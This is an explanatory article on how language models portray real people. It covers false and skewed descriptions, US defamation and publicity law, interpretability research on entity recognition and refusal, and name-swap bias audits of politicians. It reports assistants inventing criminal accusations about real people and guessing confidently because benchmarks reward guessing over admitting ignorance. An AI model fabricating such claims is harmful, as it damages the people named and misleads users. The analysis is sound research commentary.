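# How language models represent real people, and when false portrayals cause harm

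## Kinds of portrayal and the legal harms they can cause

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to ask about politicians, colleagues, prospective landlords and themselves. Much of what the assistants say is accurate, but some of it is slanted and some is entirely made up. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 outputs that he says contain invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Judge Adams noted in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that Google does not contend that the outputs are true.

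Few bad portrayals are that stark. A model can describe one senator more coldly than another without saying anything false. It can also write a speech in someone's voice at a user's request. A skewed attitude, a false statement and an imitation have different causes, and the law treats them differently.

### How a claim about a person enters an answer

In pretraining, one stage of building an assistant, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts well how documents continue. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the sources of its data as the public internet, partner companies, and users, human trainers and researchers. The data total trillions of tokens (a token is often a word or part of one), and OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* acknowledges that some of the data may include personal information.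 A filter masks part of this information. OpenAI (2025) says the filter can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. Because this distinction concerns privacy rather than accuracy, a false biography of the scientist would presumably get through.

Bad data is only one source of false claims. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced models' errors back to their training text and sorted them into three types. In the first, the text contained the correct fact, but the model still produced a wrong one. In the second, the text contained a wrong fact, or a correct one that loses its meaning out of context. In the third, the text contained neither the correct fact nor a wrong one, and the model over-generalised. The same training text can contain both true and false claims about a person, such as news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy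 sites that he was born in Kenya.

For people who are not famous, gaps in the training data probably matter most. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why these gaps lead models to invent facts even when every training document is accurate. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones, and prove that a pretrained model's error rate is roughly at least double the rate at which the same model would missort. Sorting is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, but hard for birthdays, because a name gives no clue to the date and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A private person whose life is described in only one local newspaper article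 is in much the same position.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers reward the answers they want and discourage others, which can prevent some claims. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to decline requests for private information such as home addresses. But post-training can also leave models prone to guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Whether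 a model guesses or declines depends partly on entity recognition, an internal process that detects whether the model has stored facts about a name.

Many assistants also search the web. Software adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This can supply information the model lacks, but a page may be wrong or may concern somebody else. The law firm Haynes Boone imagines a reporter who asks about a college football player and is told about the drunk-driving arrest of another player with the same name. The summary may also be wrong even when the page is right. *HALoGEN* treats this as a separate source of error, in which the model makes an inference that the supplied text does not support.

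### Four kinds of portrayal

Take an invented city councillor, Dorrit Vasskamp.

The mildest case is a *skewed description*. A user asks a model for short profiles of Vasskamp and a colleague with a nearly identical voting record. The model describes the colleague as "a seasoned pragmatist" and Vasskamp as "a combative and divisive presence". Neither profile contains a false date or event, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a slant.

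An *unprompted fabrication* is a specific false statement about a person that the model produces without a source when the user wanted information and did not ask for fiction. For example, a user asks where Vasskamp went to university. The model names the right one, then adds that she left the board of a charity in 2016 after stealing from it. She never sat on the board, and no document connects her with it. Many fabrications, such as a false birthday for Kalai, do no damage.

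In a *false summary of a real page*, the assistant misstates an accurate source. For example, a newspaper reports that Vasskamp gave evidence for the prosecution at a bribery trial, and the assistant writes "Vasskamp stood trial for bribery" with a link to the article. The link makes the error worse, because few readers will open it and most will assume it supports the sentence. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges something close to this in a suit against Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the complaint describes a search summary that cited Wikipedia as the source for a life sentence that the article did not mention.

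The last kind is the *requested portrayal*, which includes fiction, satire, fake quotations and imitations of a voice or face. For example, a user asks for a monologue in which Vasskamp boasts of selling the town park to her brother-in-law, and the model writes it. The monologue has not yet deceived anyone, and whether it does depends on how the user presents it. It is a joke at an office party, but it becomes a false claim about what she said and did if the user posts it as the transcript of a leaked recording.

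The boundary of this last category is unclear. Suppose a user wrongly believes there was a park sale and asks what Vasskamp said about it, and the model invents a quotation. The user's false premise prompted the error, but the user wanted a fact, so this is better classed as a fabrication.

### Association, skew and stability

An *association* is a model's tendency to link a person's name with certain traits, topics or feelings. For example, a model might mention doping in nearly everything it writes about a particular cyclist. That association may be fair if the cyclist served a ban for it.

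A *skew* is the difference between how a model treats one name and how it treats a comparable name in the same context. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, measure it by holding a sentence fixed and changing only the name. They write each sentence so that the right label is the same whoever is named. For example, if the sentence says that financial disclosures have revealed someone's undisclosed business ties, the right label is "conflict of interest". If the model's answer changes when the name does, the name must have caused the change.

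The arithmetic is simple. The model assigns a probability to each possible label, and the researchers convert these into a single score, *s*, which is higher when the model leans towards favourable labels. They then compare it with the mean (μ) and the standard deviation (σ) of the scores that all the names in the test received in the same sentence:

δ = (*s* − μ) / σ

The researchers average δ over about a thousand sentences per task. A negative result means that the model treats this name less favourably than the average name, which can happen simply because it treats the others favourably. The researchers stress that the scores describe tendencies of the model, not the people or organisations named.

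*Stability* is how far an association persists across reworded prompts, repeated sampling, different languages and new model versions. Elbouanani and colleagues ran their test on sixteen models, in English, Russian and Chinese, with four forms of prompt. Such checks matter because models usually choose their words partly at random, so one hostile answer may be due to chance. Stability matters less for a fabrication, because a false accusation that appears once in a hundred answers can still reach an employer.

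A negative skew may be accurate, since Vasskamp may really be more combative than her colleague in ways that their similar voting records do not capture. Even an unfair skew may be lawful, because it may consist entirely of emphasis and adjectives, or of a shift in probabilities that no reader ever sees, and none of the three legal claims below covers these. A skew can still do harm. A model that relies on a person's name when the text it is given already settles the question performs the task badly, which matters to anyone who uses it to sort reports about people.

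### What the three claims protect

*Defamation* is essentially a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that damages a person's reputation. According to Adams, a plaintiff in Delaware must allege that the statement was defamatory, that it reached a third party, that it referred to the plaintiff, that the third party understood its defamatory character, and that injury followed. Other states word the test differently.

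Lawyers call the communication *publication*, and it requires only one reader. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, an early 2026 memo from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, an answer to a single user may be enough if the court treats the AI company, rather than the user who typed the prompt, as the speaker. If only Vasskamp asks the question and reads the answer, there is no publication.

*False light* is a US privacy claim that some states do not recognise. It protects people against publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of them, even if it does not damage their reputation. For example, a widely read but entirely invented account might describe how Vasskamp overcame an abusive childhood. Readers might admire her for it, but she might still find it deeply offensive, and so might a court. Publicity here means exposure to the public at large, whereas defamation requires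 only one reader.

The *right of publicity* protects a person's control over the commercial use of their identity, including their name, face, voice and other recognisable marks. It depends little on whether the portrayal is false. If an advertiser clones Vasskamp's voice without permission to read out a mattress's correct dimensions, it takes away her control over how her voice is used, even though the advertisement is accurate.

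### Public figures, private figures and actual malice

A defamation plaintiff in the United States must also prove fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who the plaintiff is. The rule dates from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a suit by an Alabama police commissioner over an advertisement that criticised the treatment of civil rights protesters. The Supreme Court held that a public official must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. Despite the name, the plaintiff does not have to prove spite, and spite alone is not enough. The Court later extended the rule to public figures who hold no office.

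The U.S. Supreme Court set the limits of the rule in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth killed by a policeman. A magazine that published the views of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called Gertz a "Leninist" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. Its editor made no effort to check these claims. Gertz would still have lost under the actual malice test, because failing to investigate does not amount to recklessness, which requires the publisher to be highly aware that the statement is probably false. This editor knew nothing about Gertz except what he had read in the article.

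But the Court held that Gertz was a private figure, so the actual malice test did not apply to him. Private people have fewer opportunities to rebut false statements, and they have not chosen to invite public comment. States may therefore let them win by proving a lesser degree of fault, generally negligence, but may not impose liability without fault. Private plaintiffs who do not prove actual malice can recover only for actual injury, not presumed or punitive damages.

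There are two kinds of public figures. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a few people have such power and influence that they are public figures for all purposes. More often, someone steps into a particular controversy to influence it and is a public figure only for that controversy.

The distinction can be worth a lot of money. In *Times v. Sullivan*, Kennedy discusses the August 2026 verdict for Kai Spears, a former college basketball player whom the *New York Times* had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting. Spears won $9.25 million, including $7.5 million in punitive damages.

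The actual malice standard remains the law. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined a request from the lawyer Alan Dershowitz to reconsider *Sullivan* (Law360, *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit*). That autumn a federal judge dismissed President Trump's suit against the *Wall Street Journal* over a birthday letter to Jeffrey Epstein. According to Edmondson's *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (2026), the judge rejected the argument that the paper had to disregard the rest of its reporting once Trump called the letter a fake. Trump has appealed the dismissal.

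All of this assumes a publisher with a state of mind. No editor reads a chatbot's answer before it goes out, and Quinn Emanuel finds it implausible to say that a probabilistic model "knew" its next word was false. People at the company must therefore be the ones who know the statement is false. They might learn this from a complaint by the person concerned, though the Trump ruling suggests that a bare denial may not be enough.

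### The four examples under the three claims

As an elected councillor, Vasskamp would have to prove actual malice.

| Output | Defamation | False light | Right of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with "combative and divisive" | Weak: a judgement, with no false fact behind it | Weak, for the same reason | Very weak: the profile advertises nothing |
| Invented theft from a charity | Strong on falsity and harm; fault is the obstacle | Doubtful if only one user saw it | Very weak |
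| "Stood trial for bribery", with a link to an accurate article | Strong on falsity and harm; fault is the obstacle | Better, if the summary reached many people | Very weak |
| Requested monologue about the park | Weak while it is plainly a joke; much stronger against a user who posts it as real | Weak as a joke; stronger if it circulates widely as real | Weak for satire; strong if someone uses her voice to sell a product |

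If Vasskamp were a dentist with no public role, the claim in the defamation column would be easier to prove. She would need to show only that the company had been careless, although without proof of actual malice she would also have to prove that the falsehood harmed her. The first row would hardly change, because an adjective would still not be a false statement of fact under the lower standard of fault.

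## What happens inside a model when it reads a person's name

Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits the sentence into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in every list. Most of the models discussed here have a few dozen layers. Each layer makes its additions using two kinds of component. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. *MLPs* (multi-layer perceptrons) are banks of simple units called neurons. They process one token at a time and appear to hold many of the facts the model has memorised. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

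Researchers call these numbers *activations*. With an open model, they can read the activations and change them while the model runs, which lets them test what causes an answer.

### From a name to a fact

Suppose a user asks a model which team LeBron James plays for. Many people share the name "James", so the model has to combine that token with what came before. In the early layers, attention heads copy the earlier parts of the name to its last token, so the list of numbers at "James" comes to represent the whole name. MLPs in the early and middle layers then add attributes stored for that name, such as his sport and his teams. In later layers, other attention heads copy the attribute that answers the question to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

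Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested this pathway in two versions of Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They ran each model on two prompts, one about something it had facts about and one about something it did not. They then copied part of the activations from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer moved, for example from "Warriors" towards "Lakers". This showed that early heads merge the name into its last token and later heads carry attributes to the end of the prompt. The evidence that MLPs add the attributes in between comes mainly from older work they cite.

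The later heads carry related information as well as the fact itself. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 18 of the smaller Gemma promoted the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. It also promoted "Niagara", presumably because the Raptors play in Toronto.

### Neurons for individual people

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that give access to everything a model has stored about one person or thing. They took 200 popular entities, including 48 people (a category that included Thor and King Arthur). For each entity, they ran prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and ranked every neuron by how strongly and consistently it responded at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

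The neuron for Barack Obama is in layer 2. When the researchers reversed its activation and tripled its strength, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on their scale, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. In a second test, they took 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name and replaced the name with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They then set the activations at X to those of an average entity and switched on one neuron. The correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time when they switched on the neuron for the original name, and 1.8% of the time when they switched on a neuron for some other entity.

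Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron. The map of neurons barely changed when the developers turned the base model into an assistant. The test of other languages used the name of a city, Paris, not a person.

For many people, the method found no such neuron. Suppressing the top neuron had the expected effect for 131 of the 200 entities but only 26 of the 48 people. It worked for Obama, Trump and Al Gore, but not for George W. Bush or Elizabeth II. Helen of Troy has the same top neuron as the city of Troy, so some of these neurons may respond to a word more than to a person. Yona and colleagues also chose how strongly to activate the neuron separately for each entity, which probably inflates the 63.3% figure, and they found weaker effects in other model families. They tested only popular entities, so their results do not show whether a councillor like Dorrit Vasskamp would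 have such a neuron.

### Features for known and unknown names

For most people, the more basic question is whether the model has stored anything about them. Ferrando and colleagues looked for an internal signal of this in their main experiment.

They began with 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. They had the model complete sentences about each one's attributes, which for a player were birthplace, birth date and teams. If the model got at least two attributes right, they labelled the entity *known*. If it got every attribute wrong, they labelled it *unknown*, and they discarded the rest. The labels describe what the model can recall, so a fairly famous player can count as unknown. Some labels are probably wrong, since a model can guess a birthplace correctly. Basketball players were the only people in the data.

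Next they needed to find the signal among thousands of numbers. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. Many of the entries end up corresponding to a recognisable concept. Each entry is a direction in the model's internal activity, or *feature*. In symbols:

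x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is how active that feature is. For any token, nearly all the a's are zero.

For every feature in every layer, Ferrando and colleagues measured how often it was active on the last token of a known name (f_known) and of an unknown name (f_unknown). The *separation score* is the difference between the two:

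s_known = f_known − f_unknown

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

A feature that was active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would have a "known" score of 0.85. The researchers calculated the scores separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by the lowest of its four scores, so that a feature that worked only for songs could not come first. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random text. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked near layer 9 and then levelled off.

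The top "known" feature responds to the name LeBron James, while the top "unknown" feature responds to Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, and to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of Michael Jordan.

Famous names are common sequences of tokens, but the features probably don't just track how predictable the text is. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity with the predictability of each token in a large body of web text, and the correlations were below 0.07 in all three models they studied. A harder test used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on only 53% of them, though the model should not have recognised any.

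### Steering a model towards refusal or invention

A feature that is active on unknown names might have no effect on the answer. To find out, Ferrando and colleagues steered the assistant version of the model. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

They set α so that the addition was about twice as large as the activations, a strong intervention. They then asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it declined to answer for lack of information.

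Raising the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B produced refusals almost every time for all four entity types. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers instead altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. As a control, they steered with ten randomly chosen features.

Raising the "known" feature had a weaker effect. In the researchers' example, the model normally declined to answer a question about the invented Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer with the feature raised. Across the 100 questions, however, refusals fell only slightly. The evidence that the "unknown" feature causes refusals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the "known" feature causes the model to make up answers.

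A model can also invent details without any steering. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin, although the researchers had classed him as unknown to the model. When they steered it moderately towards "unknown", it replied that it had no access to such information. At the highest steering strength, its output began to break down. The model may have guessed Berlin because the surname looks German. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* suggests that models rely on the name itself when they have little stored information about a politician.

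The feature seems to work by interfering with the last stage of factual recall. The heads that extract attributes pay less attention to an unknown name than to a known one, and raising the "unknown" feature reduces their attention even to a known name. The researchers tested this against ten random features in each of three models, with uneven results:

| Test by Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
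|---|---|---|---|
| New songs on which the "unknown" feature was active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| New songs on which the "known" feature was active | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Random features that reduced attention significantly less than the top "unknown" feature | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Random features that increased attention significantly less than the top "known" feature | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

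In Gemma 2 9B, the "unknown" feature ranked second did much better than the one ranked first, outperforming nine of the ten random features. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, raising the "unknown" feature again increased refusals, but raising the "known" feature did not reduce them.

The dictionary of features came from the base model, before the post-training that teaches an assistant to decline. The base model therefore already had a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training probably connected that signal to declining. The connection is imperfect. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, so asking a model whether it has heard of someone is a poor way to find out.

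### Declining as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million features. They traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt, then checked the result by intervening in the real model.

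One experiment used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". In an ordinary conversation, its reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. Researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are activated by features that respond to almost any conversation with the assistant. Declining is therefore the default, before the model has processed anything about the person. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, also appears to be on by default and makes declining more likely.

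When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by raising the "known" features in the question about Batkin, and the model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

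Raising the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, even though raising the "unknown" feature had made Gemma decline a question about a famous player. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers suspect they found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes.

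### A familiar name and a missing fact

The default of declining to answer fails when the model recognises a person but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors and a less familiar name.

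Batson's name activated none of the "known answer" features. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and these partly suppressed the features for declining. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model declined the question about Karpathy too. They suggest that recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the refusal, although the model had no paper of his to cite. Once the model had started to answer, it used its stored link between Karpathy and deep learning to produce a plausible title.

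If this happens widely, the people most exposed to fabrication are little-known people who appear in the training text a few times. A model has plenty of facts about a president, and a name that is absent from its training text should leave the default refusal in place. Vasskamp falls in between. A few newspaper articles might make her name familiar enough to suppress the refusal without supplying the name of her university. This extrapolates from one worked example, but it fits the established finding, summarised in *PhantomBench* (2026), that models fabricate more about things that are rare in their training text.

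When a model makes such an error, its internal process can be much the same as when it recalls a fact correctly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that have no strong link to the subject from those that draw on a link the model has learned, and reports this similarity for the second kind. Detectors that read a Llama model's internal states scored between about 0.48 and 0.69 on those answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model has learned to associate Vasskamp with a bribery trial because she gave evidence at it, that association could produce both the true statement that she testified and the false one that she stood trial.

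Results from a much larger model are more encouraging. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Their prompts included requests for information about famous people. On Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than seven times the parameters of the largest model in the Gemma and Llama experiments above, a probe scored 0.87 on the same scale, compared with 0.71 for a method that generates several answers and checks whether they agree.

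These figures depend on labels from another AI model with web search, and some of those labels are wrong. In a test with planted errors, the labelling caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Probes that work well on average could still miss the errors that draw on a real association, if those are a minority. The probes show that a large model's activations contain information about whether a detail is invented, but Obeso and colleagues did not repeat the steering tests, so their work does not show that recognition features control refusals in models that large.

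### Politics, sentiment and stored attitudes

Everything so far concerns facts. A skewed description would require something else, such as a stored attitude towards the person, and there is much less evidence of that inside models.

Models hold information about where politicians stand. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open models to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians, the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the President. The prompts gave only the politician's name and profession. They then trained a probe on each attention head to predict a score that political scientists derive from voting records, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For politicians not used to train the probes, predictions from the best single head in each model had a rank correlation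 of about 0.85 with the actual scores.

Party membership accounts for much of that. The two parties barely overlap on this score, so a probe that separated them perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would reach about 0.75. The rest suggests that the models also contain some information about differences within each party.

Kim and colleagues could also make a model's answers more liberal or more conservative by changing the activations of the same heads. But a model that places Elizabeth Warren on the left has represented a fact about her, and the probe does not measure whether the model favours her. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) provides even less evidence about attitudes to individuals. It describes a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, derived from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. That direction separates Republican from Democratic writing very well, but the paper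 does not test how the model responds to the politicians' names.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that sentiment also has a direction inside several small models, and used it to make a model's film reviews more negative. They also studied how models attach feelings to a person within a passage. They described two invented characters, one who loves parties and one who hates them, wrote that both were invited to a gala, and asked how one of them felt. In Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, attention heads gathered the relevant sentiment at the comma after each character's description and later where the character's name was repeated.

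The commas mattered almost as much as the words before them. When the researchers replaced only the information stored at the commas, the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell by 37%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%. In versions with irrelevant text between the description and the question, punctuation mattered more as the gap grew, until it mattered slightly more than the descriptions. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) discusses a similar process for facts in a prompt, in which a model gathers information about a group of entities at the last one and retrieves it from there.

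This may matter when an assistant searches the web. A hostile article about Vasskamp could lead the model to associate her name with negative sentiment for one answer, even if the model had stored nothing about her. However, Tigges and colleagues tested only invented people in short stories, and they used models much smaller than today's assistants.

None of these experiments shows a model storing a liking or dislike for a particular real person. To show this, researchers would have to find the model's features or neurons for that person and change the tone of a description by altering them, while the facts stay the same. Yona and colleagues came fairly close, because their templates for locating neurons included "reputation" and "main criticism", but they then tested only whether the model recalled facts, such as the name of someone's spouse.

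## Tests that swap one name for another

To look for a skew without examining the model's internals, researchers can change only the name in a sentence and compare the outputs.

Models often choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the name. To account for this, researchers either switch off the randomness or measure how often a trivial edit, such as a changed comma, alters the answer. A name also carries several kinds of information. "Marine Le Pen" identifies one politician, but it also suggests a French woman, and a model that recognises the name may have stored her party. A swap shows that something about the name mattered, but researchers have to choose the replacement carefully to find out what.

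### First names and famous people

Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave language models a first name and looked at the most probable next word. If "Trump" nearly always follows "Donald", the model is in effect treating any Donald as Donald Trump. These were the results for GPT2-XL, a 2019 model that OpenAI trained on web pages:

| First name | Name alone | After "A new report from CNN says that" | After "A newly published biography of" | After "I want to introduce you to my best friend," |
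|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump, 70.8% | Trump, 99.0% | Trump, 93.2% | Trump, 34.1% |
| Hillary | Clinton, 80.9% | Clinton, 91.6% | Clinton, 82.9% | Clinton, 46.5% |
| Bernie | Sanders, 66.8% | Sanders, 95.9% | Sanders, 84.8% | Sanders, 24.9% |
| Elizabeth | a comma, 4.7% | Warren, 90.1% | Taylor, 17.1% | no surname |

"Trump" is a sensible guess for Donald's surname in a sentence about a CNN report, but a poor one when Donald is somebody's best friend, since Donald ranked 15th in US census data on common first names. The training text made a large difference to how often models guessed the famous surname. Given only the first name, GPT2-XL produced it for 50.7% of people who were often in the US news, while an earlier OpenAI model, trained on fiction, did so for none of them.

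The researchers then had each model write 50 continuations of "Donald is a", and 50 for each of over a hundred other names, and used a separate program to score how negative they were. GPT2-XL's continuations for Donald averaged 0.546, nearly three standard deviations above the mean of 0.331 for all names. But the most negative name was Alice, at 0.620, so fame cannot explain the whole ranking.

Finally, they tested models that answer questions about a passage. They wrote 26 templates with slots for two names, swapped the names, and counted how often the answer changed when it should not have. For RoBERTa-large, an open model from 2019, the answer changed 9.8% of the time overall and 34.6% of the time when one of the names was Hillary. Extra training on another set of reading-comprehension questions halved the rate for Hillary. Versions of the model trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles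 that use names interchangeably, changed their answers at most 2.5% of the time.

Current models seem much less prone to confuse people who share only a first name. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people who had a celebrity's first name and a different surname. None of the models assigned the celebrity's occupation, age or country to these people. But this tested facts, and I know of no reason to assume the tone of a continuation would follow the same pattern.

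### Politicians' names in news sentences

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, used full names and a much larger test. In target-oriented sentiment classification, a model decides whether a sentence is positive, neutral or negative about one particular person in it. They preferred this to Buyl and colleagues' method of having models describe public figures, because that method relies on another model to judge the descriptions.

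They took 450 sentences from European news reports, 150 for each label, and wrote a male and a female version of each. They discarded sentences that fitted only the original person. For example, they dropped one about Angela Merkel's coalition talks with the Social Democrats, because a politician from another country could not form a coalition with a German party. They used versions of the sentences in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

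The names belonged to 1,319 politicians from a range of countries and political alignments who appear often in the news. The researchers could not balance the list by gender. Men made up 75% of the politicians overall and 90% of those on the far right. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, labelled every sentence with every name in every language, producing nearly 25 million labels (450 sentences × 1,319 names × 7 models × 6 languages). The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer, which removes most of the randomness.

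To measure how much the labels varied, they used *entropy*, a standard measure of how evenly a set of answers is spread. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of names that receive each label for one sentence, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Suppose a model labels a sentence positive for 70% of the names, neutral for 20% and negative for 10%. The three terms come to 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, so the entropy is about 1.16 bits. If every name receives the same label, the entropy is 0. An even three-way split gives the maximum, about 1.58. The *inconsistency* of a model in one language is the mean entropy over all *m* sentences:

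IC = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_m) / *m*

If the test consisted of only two sentences, one with the 70/20/10 split and one with identical labels, the inconsistency would be 0.58.

A model can get a perfect score of 0 without being good at the task, by labelling everything neutral. A high score doesn't show who is worse off, because the entropy is the same whether the 10% of negative labels fall on far-right politicians or on a random selection. Difficult sentences also push the score up. In a preliminary test of four models with the original names, the chosen prompt produced F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between 0.53 and 0.74, so many labels were wrong before anyone swapped a name. For these reasons, the researchers also reported accuracy and average sentiment, counting positive labels as 1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1.

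### Who received better and worse labels

All 42 combinations of model and language showed some inconsistency. On average, the models gave more positive labels to politicians on the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those on the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

The skews were also larger in bigger models. Llama 3 8B showed no significant skew against far-right politicians in Arabic, but Llama 3 70B did. The bigger models were also more consistent across languages. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that large models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text. Aya-Expanse-32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, had stronger skews than other models in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Its developers relied heavily on text translated from English and other widely used languages,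 which may have transferred skews from those languages.

The pattern has exceptions. In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini treated right-wing politicians significantly worse than far-right ones. The paper's significance test results for that model are identical in English and Chinese to four decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error, so at least one of the two sets is unreliable.

Among individuals, Adolf Hitler had the most negative average, at −0.81. Marine Le Pen scored −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. The highest score was only +0.14, for the Italian anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, scored +0.12.

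Le Pen's score may partly reflect the prompt, which contained nine worked examples. One of them, labelled "negative", was a sentence about protest voters who had backed the "discourse espoused by Marine Le Pen". The sentence is not obviously critical of her, so the example may have led the models to label other sentences negative because they named her.

The example cannot be the whole explanation, because Elbouanani and colleagues later found similar results with and without worked examples. Their 2026 audit tested 984 politicians' names. Le Pen scored −0.52, Trump −0.87 and Ardern +0.55, in standard deviations from the average name. The effects were again larger in English than in Russian or Chinese, and somewhat stronger in larger models. Turning a base model into an assistant weakened them only slightly.

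The 2026 results also depended on the task. When models had to identify a politician's aims, they tended to choose labels such as "populism" for far-right politicians. When they had to judge leadership, they treated far-right politicians very slightly better than the rest. These results are more likely to come from learned associations between particular words and politicians than from a single stored dislike of the far right.

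### Do similar politicians get similar labels?

The 2025 study also compared politicians in pairs. For each politician, the researchers listed the labels a model gave across all the sentences. They then calculated the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists follow the same pattern. If one politician received +1, 0, −1 and +1 on four sentences and another received +1, 0, −1 and 0, their similarity would be 0.82.

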